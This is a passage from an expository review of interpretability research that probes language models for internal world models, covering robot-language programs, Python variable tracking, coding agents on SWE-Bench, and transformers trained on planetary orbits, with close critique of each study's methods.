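With the flip, the largest probe lost only 1.7 points. A capable probe could reach 80.6% either by executing a list of instructions under the new meanings or by reading the robot's original state and mirroring it. The flip can't distinguish between these explanations, so the 1.7-point drop can't be taken as the model's share of the score.

The pattern across probes fits the mirroring explanation. If the robot started facing north or south, mirroring swaps east and west, and if it started facing east or west, mirroring swaps north and south. Converting a direction therefore requires combining it with the starting direction in a way that a weighted sum cannot. A probe with even one hidden layer can do this, so the linear probe should have the largest drop, and it did. But larger probes are also better at executing instructions, so they would have small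 drops under the syntactic record hypothesis too.

The adversarial drops are larger, but this may be partly because the task is harder. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under the adversarial meanings, compared with two under the original ones. The robot's direction therefore changes more often and is probably harder to work out, even from a perfect list of instructions. The flip doesn't have this problem, because a mirrored path has the same number of turns.

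The final grids could also favour the original meanings. If the model's program is correct, the grids show where the robot ends up under those meanings, but nothing in the text shows where it would end up under the flipped ones. So a probe that used the stored text could do better on the original states even if the model had never tracked the robot.

In the experiment with empty final grids, the flip drops for the current state shrank to 0.4 points for the linear probe, 0.1 with one hidden layer and 0.2 with two. The drops for the state one step in the past were at most 0.7 points. This suggests that much of the original flip effect depended on the final grids, though the model was also processing an unfamiliar kind of text. The adversarial drops for the current state remained large, between 7.0 and 12.5 points.

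Jin and Rinard consider the flip an especially demanding control because a probe can often infer the flipped state by reflecting the original one. They also point out that, even with the final grids hidden, the linear probe's small advantage on the original meanings grew as the model wrote more correct programs. In the main experiment, the two-layer probe's flip gap grew in the same way, but its adversarial gap had no statistically significant relationship with program correctness (p = 0.17).

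Jin and Rinard later developed a second method in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), which treats the generation of the training text and the probing of the model as parts of one causal system. A researcher can then intervene on the process that generates the text and trace how its hidden variables, such as the robot's intermediate states, influence the model's internal representations. Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), uses both methods and concludes there is strong evidence that language models learn the hidden variables behind their training text.

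Jin and Rinard did not report a comparison with a probe on the raw text, though one would have helped. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count a representation of the world as learned only if the same kind of probe could not extract it directly from the network's input. In the robot experiment, testing this would mean giving each probe the starting grids, the final grids and the instructions so far.

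### Whether the model uses the state

A probe can find the robot's state inside the model even if the model doesn't use that state to choose instructions. Rinard told MIT News that whether the model does use it is "an intriguing open question" that the experiments were not designed to answer. The altered-meanings control doesn't answer it either, because it changes the labels and retrains the probe but leaves the model's computation unchanged.

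To test whether the model uses its representation of the robot's state, researchers could edit the hidden states to represent, say, a robot facing west instead of east, and check whether the model's next instructions suit a robot facing west. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes a similar experiment on models that solve Rubik's cubes, in which researchers edited a model's internal representation of one cube position towards another and checked whether its next move was good for the new position. This worked more often in models that had been explicitly trained to represent the cube. Editing can also reveal information that a probe misses. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), interventions succeeded on a model even though linear probes could rarely recover its full program state.

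Averaging over all layers also hides at which layer information appears. Separate results for each layer of the robot experiment might have shown a progression from instructions to states, like the one from numbers to their sum in the addition study by Sun, Stolfo and Sachan. Researchers also can't tell from the average which layer to edit to test whether the model uses the state.

The simplicity of the language is another limitation. Jin acknowledged to MIT News that the language was very simple and the model relatively small. Because the language has no loops or branches, a probe can compute the current state by working through the stored instructions once, in order, and it is hard to rule out that the probe did this. A loop would make that computation much harder for a small probe, because a few lines of text can stand for hundreds of steps.

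## Recovering variable values and test outcomes from models that read real code

Python has loops, branches and function calls, which Jin and Rinard left out of their robot language. Researchers have probed models that read Python, from a few lines of assignments to whole software repositories. In some studies, they also changed the model's hidden states to test whether it uses the information a probe can decode from them.

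### Following a value through a chain of assignments

The simplest programs only assign values to variables. For *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small model from scratch on 450,000 synthetic programs. Each has 16 assignments and a last line naming the variable whose value the model must give. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q among irrelevant assignments, and the last line names z, the model has to follow the chain from z back to 8. Chains had up to four assignments, and the trained model got more than 99.9% of test programs right.

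To find where the model carries the 8, the researchers also ran it on a copy of the program that starts with a different number, such as 3. They copied one hidden state from the altered run into the original run. If the answer changed to 3, that hidden state carried the value. In programs with longer chains, the value moved from the first assignment in layer 6 to the second in layers 7 and 8, and reached the variable in the query by layer 10. For chains of four assignments, the researchers could not trace the value past the second.

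Early in training, the model raised its accuracy from 12% to 56% by repeating the number from the first or second line, where long chains often start. When the answer was on the first line, the finished model still mostly used this shortcut, sending the number straight to the end of the program in layer 1. A probe that found the right number at the end would not show which method the model had used.

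In this experiment, Wu and colleagues used linear probes to try to read the values of all 26 possible variables from the hidden state at the end of each line. Their best probe got only 31% of the assigned variables right, and it got the full program state right only 9% of the time. Those full matches may come mostly from the first line or two, when only one or two variables have values.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the assignments it needs, but it more likely stores each value at the line that assigns it. The query comes last, and information in this model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so how the model processes the assignments can't depend on which chain is queried. Another result supports this reading. Linear classifiers identified ten components of the hidden state that predicted the number on a line's right-hand side, and swapping just those components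 changed the answer as intended 92% of the time. The value was therefore decodable at the correct position, but the failed probes looked for every value in one place.

### When the answer is decodable and when the model can use it

Chen and colleagues measured the difference between decodable and usable answers layer by layer. They used 24,300 programs, 4,050 for each of six tasks: passing a value along unchanged, doing arithmetic, choosing between branches, calling nested functions, running a loop, and executing the same loop's steps written out line by line. Each prompt ends with a comment such as "The value of result is", so the next token should be the single-digit answer. The main model is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer code model from Alibaba.

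A linear probe at each layer shows whether the answer is decodable. To test whether the rest of the network can use it, Chen and colleagues transplant the hidden state into a prompt that lacks the program:

1. They run the full prompt and save the last token's hidden state after a given layer.
2. They start a second run on the closing comment alone.
3. After the same layer of the second run, they replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one.
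4. They let the remaining layers finish, and subtract the score that the comment alone gives each digit.

The subtraction is needed because the model is strongly biased toward the digit 1 when given no program. Its most likely digit was typically about 15 times as probable as its least likely digit.

In the main model, the probe found the answer an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the network's depth, before both tests succeeded together. Across the sixteen models tested, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth.

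Part of this gap follows from how Chen and colleagues define it. They measure from the first layer where the probe is right to the first layer where the probe and the transplant are both right, so the gap can't be negative, even though the transplant succeeded before the probe in about a quarter of programs.

A probe can also be right early by luck. Over the first 15% of layers, about four in the main model, average probe accuracy was between 20% and 72%, depending on the model and the type of program. If four probes each had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one would be right 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues checked for this by requiring three correct layers in a row. The average gap stayed at around 10 layers, so luck doesn't explain most of the gap, though a quarter of the programs that had passed both tests no longer did.

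A probe that decodes an answer early may be picking out a digit that the model has read rather than an answer it has worked out. When a program passes a value along unchanged, the answer is a digit in the program's text. These programs had the earliest decodable answers, at 10% of depth on average across the models, and the longest gap, at 43%. Reading digits from the text can't fully explain early decodability, though, because answers to the loop programs usually require calculation and were decodable almost as early, at 12% of depth.

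A failed transplant doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the information. Among programs that never passed both tests at the same layer, the main model still answered 17.7% correctly, compared with 10% for a random digit. For values passed along unchanged, the figure was 41% among programs where the probe had found the answer at some layer. Some of these answers probably depend on the later layers attending to the program again, which the transplant prevents.

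### Two ways to lose a decodable answer

The two tests distinguish kinds of wrong answers that look the same in the model's output. In some programs, the correct answer becomes usable but later layers replace it with a wrong one, while in others it never becomes usable. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in the main model, excluding the few programs (at most 5.9% of a group) where the probe never found the correct answer.

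| Type of program | Usable, final answer right | Usable, final answer wrong | Never usable, settled on a wrong digit | Never usable, no clear favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value passed along | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Branches | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Nested functions | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
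| Loop written out | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |

Harder arithmetic mostly made the model lose answers that had been usable. The share of such losses rose from 25% with two steps to 48% with four. Deeper function calls instead raised the share of cases where the answer never became usable and the model had no clear favourite, from 19% at one level to 57% at three. In both cases, the layer at which the answer first became decodable barely changed.

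Chen and colleagues then tried to correct the model's wrong answers. When the model had reached a usable answer and then lost it, they took the hidden state from the layer where the answer first became usable and blended it into the state two layers later, at a weight of 30%. This corrected 47.8% of the errors on average, but it also made some correct answers wrong. In arithmetic, it corrected 40% of the errors, but only 60% of the correct answers stayed correct. For answers that never became usable, they blended the earliest decodable state into a layer near the end. This corrected 22% to 38% of the errors, and 84% to 100% of the correct answers stayed correct.

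These results are good evidence that the model's later layers can use the information the probe finds, at least sometimes. They don't provide a repair method, because choosing which state to copy requires knowing the right answer.

Chen and colleagues built a score from the last quarter of the layers that can be computed without knowing the answer for the program being judged. It is high when the transplant clearly favours one digit and the probe predicts the same digit. The score separated programs with both a usable answer and a correct output from all others with an AUROC of 0.85. However, the probe was trained on programs whose answers an interpreter had computed.

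### Loops and the same steps written out

The loop programs come in matched pairs. In one pair, both programs start with a = 3 and b = 4 and run the line "a, b = b, a + 1" four times, but one uses a loop and the other writes out the line each time. In both, the values of (a, b) go from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so a ends at 5.

The model did better with the loop than with the steps written out. The probe failed to find the answer at any layer in 1.6% of programs of each kind, and otherwise found it at similar depths. But the answer became usable less often when the steps were written out. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to what happens after the answer becomes decodable.

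They traced the difference further in 107 pairs of programs that update two variables at once. The loop and written-out versions looked alike up to layer 21, after which the model increasingly favoured the right digit in the loop version. Most of this advantage came from the layers' MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Copying the MLP outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the written-out run closed 83% of the difference in the right digit's score and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. At layer 26 alone, copying the matching output closed 60% of the difference, while copying an output from an unrelated program closed 30%.

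This shows where the advantage appears, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Both programs in a pair have the same answer, so copying a late output from the loop run may simply copy the answer. The mechanism may also differ in other models. Chen and colleagues traced a related late-layer effect in other model families and found that different components were responsible.

The loops ran only two to four times, so the text was nearly as long as the calculation. They don't test the harder case of a short loop that runs hundreds of times.

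### Probe readings when the model is wrong

When a probe finds the right value but the model outputs a wrong one, the model seems to have the information and fail to use it. *Legible Failures* (2026), by Ravulapalli, Chadha and a colleague, calls such cases legible failures. The researchers gave models a list of names paired with tasks, added distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. When the models answered wrongly, the probes were 19.6 percentage points more accurate than guessing among the listed tasks.

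In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha examined what this difference means. In their Python test, probes recovered the right value of a variable at 5.8 to 9.3 times the rate of guessing on programs that the models had got wrong. A model scores every possible next token and answers with the highest-scoring one. In 29% to 41% of cases, the value the probe recovered was the model's second choice. The probe did not beat the model's own scores on any of the six models.

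A probe can easily beat the model's answer without finding anything that is missing from the scores, because an answer contains much less information than the scores behind it. The network computes its scores from the final hidden state, so they can't contain anything about the right answer that the final hidden state lacks, though they may keep everything it has. Choosing the top score as the answer then discards the information in the other scores.

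Ravulapalli and Chadha make this precise with a two-class example. The correct answer *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The final hidden state is *Z*, and the model gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of *Z* − 2.

| Right answer | Hidden state | Score for class 0 | Score for class 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

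The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state is right every time, but the score for class 1 also identifies the correct answer, since it is −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The scores therefore keep the information that the probe finds. The model is biased towards class 0, and adding 1.5 to the class 1 score would fix every error.

The example also points to a problem with yes-or-no tasks. When the model answers wrongly, the other answer is always right, so a probe could score perfectly on the model's errors by detecting what the model is about to say and reversing it.

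A better test compares a probe on the final hidden state with a probe on the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on the task with names, using Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the hidden-state probe was right 14.0% of the time and the score probe 18.1%. The two probes did not differ detectably in how well they predicted the right answer. This is weak evidence that the hidden state and the scores hold the same information, because guessing among the six listed tasks would have been right 16.7% of the time. Neither probe had learned much that applied to the errors, perhaps because each had only about 20 training examples per possible answer and the test prompts were worded differently.

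Interventions on the same model give more evidence about whether it uses the information the probe reads. When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers pushed a hidden state towards the probe's answer and let the remaining layers run. On the fully trained model, this raised accuracy over all trials from 32% to 75%. At an early stage of training, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. Pushing towards the true answer at that early stage corrected 239 of 298 errors, compared with 56 when the probe chose the direction. The later layers could therefore respond to the push before the probe was reliable enough to guide it. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that these results don't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

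The results were less encouraging for code that people had written. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran solutions to standard Python exercises and probed four code models for the final value of a variable. Where the models made errors, the probes were 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as guessing among the values in the prompt. On a test of predicting a program's output, probes recovered the input, which is in the prompt, at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance, but the computed output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. Each model made only 7 to 12 errors on that test, below the researchers' preset minimum of 40. They conclude that a decisive test needs values that don't appear in the prompt, enough errors, and a comparison with the model's scores.

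The paper's successful Python test may not fully meet the first condition. The paper describes the values as absent from the surface of the text, yet it compares the probes with guessing among values that appear in the prompt, so it's unclear how much the model had to compute to get the right value.

### Test results in real repositories

Coding agents work on programs far too large for this kind of probe experiment, so Silva and colleagues probed for facts about the whole program instead of the values of its variables. They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, and two sets of repair tasks, SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. After every edit, they recorded whether the code parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the agent had broken a test that used to pass.

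Linear probes predicted whether the current program passed its tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. They predicted whether fewer tests were failing than at the start with an AUROC of up to 0.84. They could barely predict whether the code parsed on SWE-Bench-Verified, where it nearly always did, but reached 0.78 on SWE-Bench-Pro, which covers more languages and has many more failures. Most scores were highest in the middle layers.

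These scores may have simpler explanations than the model representing whether the program is correct. Each task begins with failing tests, so a probe can score better just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Agents also run tests as they work, so the results appear in the text the model reads. A probe might also recognise signs that a task is easy. Silva and colleagues' shuffled labels don't rule out any of these explanations. A probe given only the step number, the number of edits and the latest test output would be a useful baseline.

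Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program after future edits. For Laguna, the AUROC for predicting whether the program would pass all tests started at about 0.77 on SWE-Bench-Verified and 0.82 on SWE-Bench-Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 up to 50 steps ahead. They use the term "latent programming horizon" for how far ahead the probes can predict, and take this as evidence that the agent represents programs it has not yet written.

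That conclusion needs a comparison with a baseline that assumes the program doesn't change, but Silva and colleagues compared their probes with chance. Across all the runs, the median was 52 steps and only two edits, so the program may well be the same 25 steps later. When Jin and Rinard tested their look-ahead probes against a no-change baseline, most failed to beat it. Performance that stays level out to 50 steps also suggests a fixed property of the task, such as its difficulty, more than a plan, which should become harder to read the further ahead it extends.

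The probes for the two measures of correctness transferred to the new benchmark without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the original one. The probe for whether code parses fell to near chance. This transfer makes it unlikely that the correctness probes had memorised particular tasks. However, an agent's progress and test output look much the same in both benchmarks, so a probe that relied on them would also transfer.

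Silva and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the agents use any of this information. They suggest testing this by pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction and measuring how the next edit changes.

### Training a model to predict what code does

If a model gets better at working out what programs do, the values of the programs' variables might become easier to decode from it. *CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a new training method. Reinforcement learning for code usually rewards a model when its program passes the tests. CodeRL+ also asks the model for the final value of each variable in its failed programs, and rewards it for the share it gets right.

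The extra training in CodeRL+ raised accuracy at predicting a function's output to 85.0%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 60.8% for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues then had each model write programs, ran them, and fitted linear probes to predict each numerical variable's final value from the hidden state at the variable's last appearance. At every layer, the probes had smaller squared errors on the CodeRL+ model than on the other two.

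The probe results are harder to trust than the accuracy figures. Jiang and colleagues split the examples within each problem, so the probe was trained and tested on different inputs to the same problem and could learn which values are typical for it. Each model also wrote its own programs, so the three sets of probes predicted different variables in different code. A fairer comparison would give all three models the same programs and test the probes on problems left out of training.

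*How Language Models Understand Nullability* (Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern, 2025) studies whether models track which variables in a program are nullable. A variable is nullable if it might hold an empty value, such as Python's None, where the program expects a number or an object. Nullability depends on every possible run of the program, so running it on a few inputs can't show that a variable is never empty, but static analysis often can. The researchers wrote 15 short programs to test whether models of different sizes, at different stages of training, handle nullable variables correctly. Models learned to do this within a small stretch of code before they could follow nullability across a whole program. The researchers also trained a probe to mark each use of a variable as nullable or not, and found that an internal representation of nullability develops as models become larger and train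 for longer.

### Where the text stops determining the answer

All of these experiments depend on an interpreter, a test suite or an analysis tool to supply the labels. But a model that reads a program often lacks something that the interpreter has. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, describe several situations in which the text doesn't let a model calculate the next state with certainty. They call for different labels:

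| Situation | Example | What a researcher can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | The program swaps two values if a random number is below 0.5 | The probability of each state |
| Hidden input or external call | The program fetches today's price from a website | The result for any given price, but not the price |
| Skipped steps | The model estimates the result of a long loop | The exact result, by running the loop |
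| Inverse question | Which input made the function return 3? | Whether a proposed input works |

When a program makes a random choice, a model reading the code can at best track the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose a program holds the list [a, b] and swaps the items with probability 0.5. The model should give each order a probability of 0.5. If the program then prints the first item and it is a, the probability of [a, b] rises to 1.

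Siems and colleagues write this as a two-part update. When the program prints something, the reader sets the probability of every state that conflicts with the output to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. When the program makes a random choice, the reader calculates each new state's probability by multiplying every old state's probability by the chance of moving from it to the new state, then adding the results. For example, if the program tries a swap twice, with a 20% chance of swapping each time, the original order has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

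An interpreter's record of one run is a poor label here because the text doesn't determine which outcome the run produces. In the last example, a probe that always picked the likelier order would match the record only 68% of the time, even if the model's representation were perfect. The better label is the probability of each outcome, which a short program can calculate by following every branch.

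A model may also store these probabilities in a form that is difficult to read. Siems and colleagues studied linear recurrent networks, which update their memory by linear operations and are an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. Such a network can set the probabilities of impossible states to zero, but it can't divide the rest by their sum, because division isn't linear. If each print statement rules out half of the remaining probability, the sum of the stored numbers shrinks by a factor of about a million after 20 print statements, though their ratios remain correct. A linear probe would have difficulty recovering the probabilities, because it can't divide by the sum either.

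When a model skips steps, its belief can differ from the correct answer, because it may have only roughly estimated the result of a long loop that an interpreter computes exactly.

Inverse questions, which ask what input would produce a given output, often have many right answers. If a function returns the last digit of a number, then 3, 13 and 4,003 all produce 3, and a label that lists only the input from one recorded run would count the others as mistakes. A researcher can avoid this by running the function on whatever input the probe returns. This check doesn't work for hidden inputs and external calls. If a program fetches a price and doubles it, a reader can see from the code how the result depends on the price, but has to look outside the program to find the price.

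## Planetary orbits: whether a model that predicts positions represents force

A researcher can train a model on only the positions of planets and then test whether it represents the force that moves them, which never appears in its data. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rules predict where a planet will be but don't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model could in principle forecast orbits using either Kepler's rules or Newton's force. Three groups have studied nearly the same case and disagree about whether the model represents force.

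### Fine-tuning an orbit model to predict force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star and up to ten planets, with positions recorded every week or every six months. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, which together covered 100 astronomical units (AU), so each bin was about 0.014 AU wide. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun.

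On new solar systems, the model predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999. Repeating the last position would already give an R² above 0.998, because most planets move little between observations, so the squared errors are more informative. The model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

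Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole model to output the force on a planet. They used the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, labelled 1% of the points on each, and scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. The model predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple method did well by looking up the two labelled points with the most similar positions, velocities and masses, so the labels contained enough information for a learner that already had those quantities.

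In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then described its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search found a different formula for each of five random samples of test points, and none resembled Newton's law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to predictions from the look-up method.

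Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model. The search found a different formula for each sample, which suggests that no simple formula fits the predictions well and that the search picks whatever suits the sample.

The test of force strength was also harder for the model than for the look-up method. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so it can't be inferred from the positions, yet doubling that mass doubles the force. The look-up method received the mass directly, while the model could learn it only from two labelled points that the researchers added for each test orbit. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their motions. The formula was then *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*),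 which grows with mass and shrinks with distance, but shrinks far too quickly. Between *r* = 1 and *r* = 10, it falls by a factor of about 8,100, compared with 100 under Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contained a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and the models had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, so failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the law. The model may not have recognised that the law applied.

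### How a model generalises from a few examples

The force tests are examples of a more general method, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when its data fit many. Despite the name, the method doesn't read hidden states. It retrains the model on small invented tasks and examines how the model generalises:

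1. The researcher chooses a set of states that the model might track, such as the positions on an Othello board, and gives each state a random label of 0 or 1.
2. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on 100 inputs with these labels and records its answers on other inputs.
3. After repeating this with 100 different sets of labels, the researcher checks which inputs tend to get the same answer.

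If the model generalises on the basis of the state, two inputs that lead to the same state should get the same answer every time. Vafa and colleagues call this measure R-IB, for respecting state. Inputs that lead to different states should often get different answers, which they call D-IB, for distinguishing state. In symbols, before rescaling:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

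Both measures are needed because a model that answers 1 to everything respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish one state from another. The published scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

The simplest test was a lattice, a row of up to five squares on which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end on the second square, so a model that tracks the walker should treat them alike. The table compares some results for the five-square lattice and Othello. "Untrained" networks started from random weights and received only the fine-tuning.

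| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design), trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained networks' top predictions were legal moves 100% of the time on the lattice and more than 99% in Othello. Their scores for respecting and distinguishing states were much lower, and on the lattice the transformer did worse than the other designs.

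Vafa and colleagues suggest that the Othello networks group boards by which moves are legal. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs that allow different moves. All five types of network showed the same pattern. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced one with some wrong squares but the same legal moves as the real board.

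The network may still represent the rest of the board. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe read almost every square correctly from a similar Othello model. Two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different ones later, so distinguishing between them can help a network predict whole games. The inductive bias probe measures which distinctions the network relies on when it has only 100 examples to learn from.

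A model can also score badly on this test even though it has learned a lot about the board. According to the table, training on Othello lowered the transformer's D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62 and left its R-IB unchanged. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on a larger task, judging which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

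Orbital states are continuous, so the researchers used random linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities as labels. They compared the model's answers with those of a learner given these quantities directly. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

### Reading force from a frozen model

Internò and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the thing it is supposed to measure. They trained the same kind of orbit model, froze it, and fitted a linear probe for force to the hidden states at the tenth of its twelve layers. They then compared the probe with other methods on 50 test sets that differed from the training data:

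| Method | Correlation with true force | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen model | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The result for full fine-tuning varied widely between test sets, with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.35. For Jupiter, its correlation was about −0.9, so the predicted force pointed roughly away from the sun. The frozen probe did well on most of the solar system, but its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its predictions for Uranus were off by about 70% even though they rose and fell at the right times.

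In the early layers, a nonlinear probe recovered force more accurately than a linear one. The difference shrank in later layers, and the linear probe was most accurate at the tenth layer. This suggests that the network gradually converts information about the orbit into a form from which a weighted sum can recover force.

Internò and colleagues think that the original model represented the force and that fine-tuning destroyed this representation. They found that fine-tuning changed the weights of the first five layers by less than 2%, but those of some deeper layers by more than 10%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between hidden states before and after fine-tuning was near 1 in the early layers and below 0.2 in the deep ones.

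To find out what was lost, they took the 20% of neurons whose weights had changed most and looked for the neuron that correlated best with each physical quantity. After fine-tuning, the best correlations with speed and with radius *r* (the planet's distance from the star) were about 0.15 lower, while the best correlation with mass was unchanged. They conclude that fine-tuning erased the model's representations of speed and radius, and that without *r* the model could no longer express an inverse-square law.

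A fall of 0.15 is too small to support the word "erased". It also applies only to single neurons, and a network can spread a quantity across many neurons or move it to different ones. A linear probe for radius, fitted to the fine-tuned model's hidden states, would test the claim more directly.

They attribute the damage to fine-tuning data that were too narrow. All eight planets orbit the same sun, so the star's mass never varied and the model could discard information it would need elsewhere. This is plausible for Vafa and colleagues' test on the solar system, but it can't explain the strange formulas, which came from the separate test on thousands of systems with varied masses.

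The narrow data also make the difference between 0.91 and 0.05 harder to interpret. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 orbits as training data for the probe, whereas the model they fine-tuned seems to have learned only from the eight orbits of the solar system. If so, the two methods differed in their data as well as in whether the model's weights could change. Fitting the probe to those eight orbits would separate the two effects.

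### How close the recovered law is to Newton's

Internò and colleagues also applied symbolic regression to their probe's output and state that it recovered the inverse-square law. The search produced seven candidate formulas, and they print three. The table shows the value each of these gives at two distances.

| Formula | At *r* = 1 | At *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law, scaled to 1 at *r* = 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
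| 1/(1/*r* + 1.16) | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| sin(sin(sin(0.07*r*) + 0.48)) | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.1/*r*² + a sine term | 0.1 + the sine term | 0.001 + the sine term |

In the two simpler formulas, the force gets stronger with distance over this range. Internò and colleagues chose the third for its balance of accuracy and simplicity and call the sine term residual noise. They don't print what is inside the sine, but a sine can range from −1 to 1, and at *r* = 10 it would have to be almost exactly zero for the inverse-square term to matter. The inverse-square term also leaves out both masses, although the force should double when the star's mass doubles.

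They report that their formula predicted the forces on the test orbits much better than the one from the fine-tuned model did. The probe's correlation of 0.91 doesn't depend on their formula. That correlation is evidence that force can be decoded, but not that the model has learned an inverse-square law.

### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the model's design. Vafa and colleagues' network starts with an unrelated random vector for each of its 7,000 bins, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the trained model's bin vectors and recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. Since the bins are evenly spaced over 100 AU, this R² corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the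 sun to Saturn.

The model's forecasts were accurate to a small fraction of an AU, so Liu and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model with such a poor map can't work out distances reliably, let alone gravity. Its later layers must recover positions in some other way, perhaps from a nonlinear code, a possibility they mention. Their experiments on a simpler problem do show that a good map needs a lot of data. With ten times as many bins, a small model needed about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

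They avoided the problem by training new models on unbinned coordinates. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, because the models learned to handle imperfect inputs. The orbits were simpler than in the earlier studies. One planet moved around a fixed star whose mass was always the same, and each orbit had 100 points separated by a time step of 0.2.

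Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions that the model can use. Under Newton's laws, the current and previous positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time step is small. A model with a longer context could instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it. To tell these methods apart, the researchers fitted linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's parameters, such as half its length, half its width and the direction of the planet's closest approach to the star. They report the best R² from any part of the network:

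| Context length | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The paper calls the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context model Keplerian. The Keplerian model made better forecasts. At intermediate context lengths, the scores changed steadily from one pattern to the other.

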